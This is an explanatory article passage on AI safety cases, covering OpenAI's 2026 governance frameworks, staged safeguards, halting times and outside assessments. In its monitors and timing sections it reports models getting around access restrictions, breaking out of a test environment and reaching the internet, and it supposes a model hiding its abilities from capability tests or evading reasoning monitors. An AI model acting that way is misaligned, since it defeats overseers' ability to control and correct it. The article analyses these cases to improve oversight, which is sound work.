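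Developers also have to decide which doubts to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve them. For the shuttle, the doubt about the slope would rank near the top, because an engineer could measure the slope in minutes and the result might invalidate the guarantee.

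The same paper adapts the Delphi method to make the probabilities in a safety case less dependent on one person's opinion. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, compare their reasons and revise their answers. The paper uses language models in place of the experts, so other people can repeat the exercise. The resulting estimates would not necessarily be more accurate, since language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. The researchers found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought trying could improve a safety case. They also recommend that outsiders search each case for flaws.

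### What AI companies now do

OpenAI's recent documents include some version of all five steps. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In the framework, the company promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This promise covers the first two steps, although the record will omit conditions that nobody foresees.

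In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

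The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the guidelines are meant to work:

- Someone other than the case's authors writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
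- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The last two rules are more specific about when to stop than many company policies. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of its intentions, not of how well the rules work.

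In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
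|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | With access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With outside users | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI states that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so safety at that stage depends on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model for real work, much of the isolation is gone, and the safety case depends more on the assumption that the model is aligned. The evidence for this assumption comes largely from tests, including some that recreate past coding sessions. It is harder to check than an assumption about isolation, because engineers can inspect the isolation but can only sample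 the model's behaviour.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a good example of gathering evidence about a defeater, because the attackers improve along with the models. But a failed escape attempt is weak evidence if the models did not try their hardest.

Outside organisations will also check some of these assumptions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, so they may be able to test claims that readers of public documents could not.

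Anthropic and Google DeepMind also write down many of their assumptions. DeepMind tests Gemini for stealth and situational awareness, but it argues for, rather than tests, the assumption that severe harm requires both.

All three companies mostly express their conclusions in words. Anthropic, for example, describes a risk as very low. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of some harms, but its framework presents the results as risk tiers with verbal descriptions. The 35 seconds in the Japanese headline is the longest it should take to stop a research model's output after an order to halt, not a measure of confidence.

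Readers can't tell from such words how much a new doubt should change the conclusion. The companies could state how much risk they would accept and which assumptions would have to fail for the risk to exceed that level, instead of guessing at a probability.

### What monitors miss

The fourth step depends on a monitor that measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not anticipated, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. Many existing safeguards judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

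OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but developers who test a monitor on the failures that prompted it will tend to overestimate how well it catches new ones.

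On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards during limited internal use in the several weeks since it had restored access. A day later, it disclosed that models had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The earlier statement could still be true, but the clean record in internal use had provided little protection in the evaluation.

Many monitors read a language model's written reasoning, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. This monitoring also relies on the assumption that models will reveal such intentions. In OpenAI's framework, that assumption fails at the second of three tiers for loss of control, which includes models that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read their reasoning. However, a model could use this ability to hide its performance when OpenAI tests whether it has reached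 that tier.

### Failures that outrun the response

A warning has to come early enough for the system to act on it. If the shuttle's software detects poor grip only when an emergency stop begins, it is too late to approach more slowly. The monitor has to measure grip before an obstacle appears, or the shuttle has to drive slowly wherever the grip is unknown.

OpenAI had a similar problem with timing in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. The new 35-second limit alone would have saved little of that time, because it is measured from when someone gives the order to stop. A more important change is that training now stops automatically when the monitor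 detects that a model has reached the internet.

Even 35 seconds is long for some systems. Knight Capital's faulty software sent an average of about 1,500 orders a second, so it would have sent more than 50,000 in that time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, and that its research models also stop if the central halting system breaks down. Stopping in that case is valuable because it does not depend on anybody noticing the fault.

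Stopping is also not always safe. A driverless car that halts in a fast lane creates a new hazard, so its developers need a backup action that works under the conditions that made the original assumption fail. Braking harder is not such a backup for a shuttle that detects ice, because ice reduces the grip that braking depends on.

### New versions

After every update, the assessor must decide whether the old evidence still applies. Suppose the shuttle's developers update its software every six weeks, and the assessor treats each version as a new system. At 50 trips a day, each version would complete 2,100 trips. Even with no failures, that record could not support a 95% upper bound below 1 in 700 on the probability of failure per trip. To justify a tighter bound, the assessor needs a reason to carry over some evidence from earlier versions, such as proof that the update did not change the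 braking code.

Developers of language models can collect far more trials in six weeks, but they have less reason to assume that a new model will behave like the old one. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A safety case that assumed a model could not find a new flaw in its own test environment might have been sound for earlier models, but would need a new argument for Astra.

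A model's abilities can also appear to grow without any change by its developer, because users may find better prompts or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. Both rules are cautious, as is the shuttle's allowance for a pedestrian approaching at any speed up to a limit.

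A company that builds products on someone else's model has less control. *A Structured Approach* points out that the supplier may change the model without notice, so the company can't assume that the system it assessed is the one it is running. The company could insist on a fixed version and rerun its tests before accepting a new one, but it would still know little about how the supplier trained and tested the model.

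Barrett and colleagues explored this problem with a hypothetical robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, to use as part of its own safety case, but that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases. They also considered a promise to take the agent out of use if it became dangerous. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, or the agent's abilities might grow during the period that the promise covered. By the time the company withdrew its claim about the agent, robots containing the agent's code might already be working in customers' factories.
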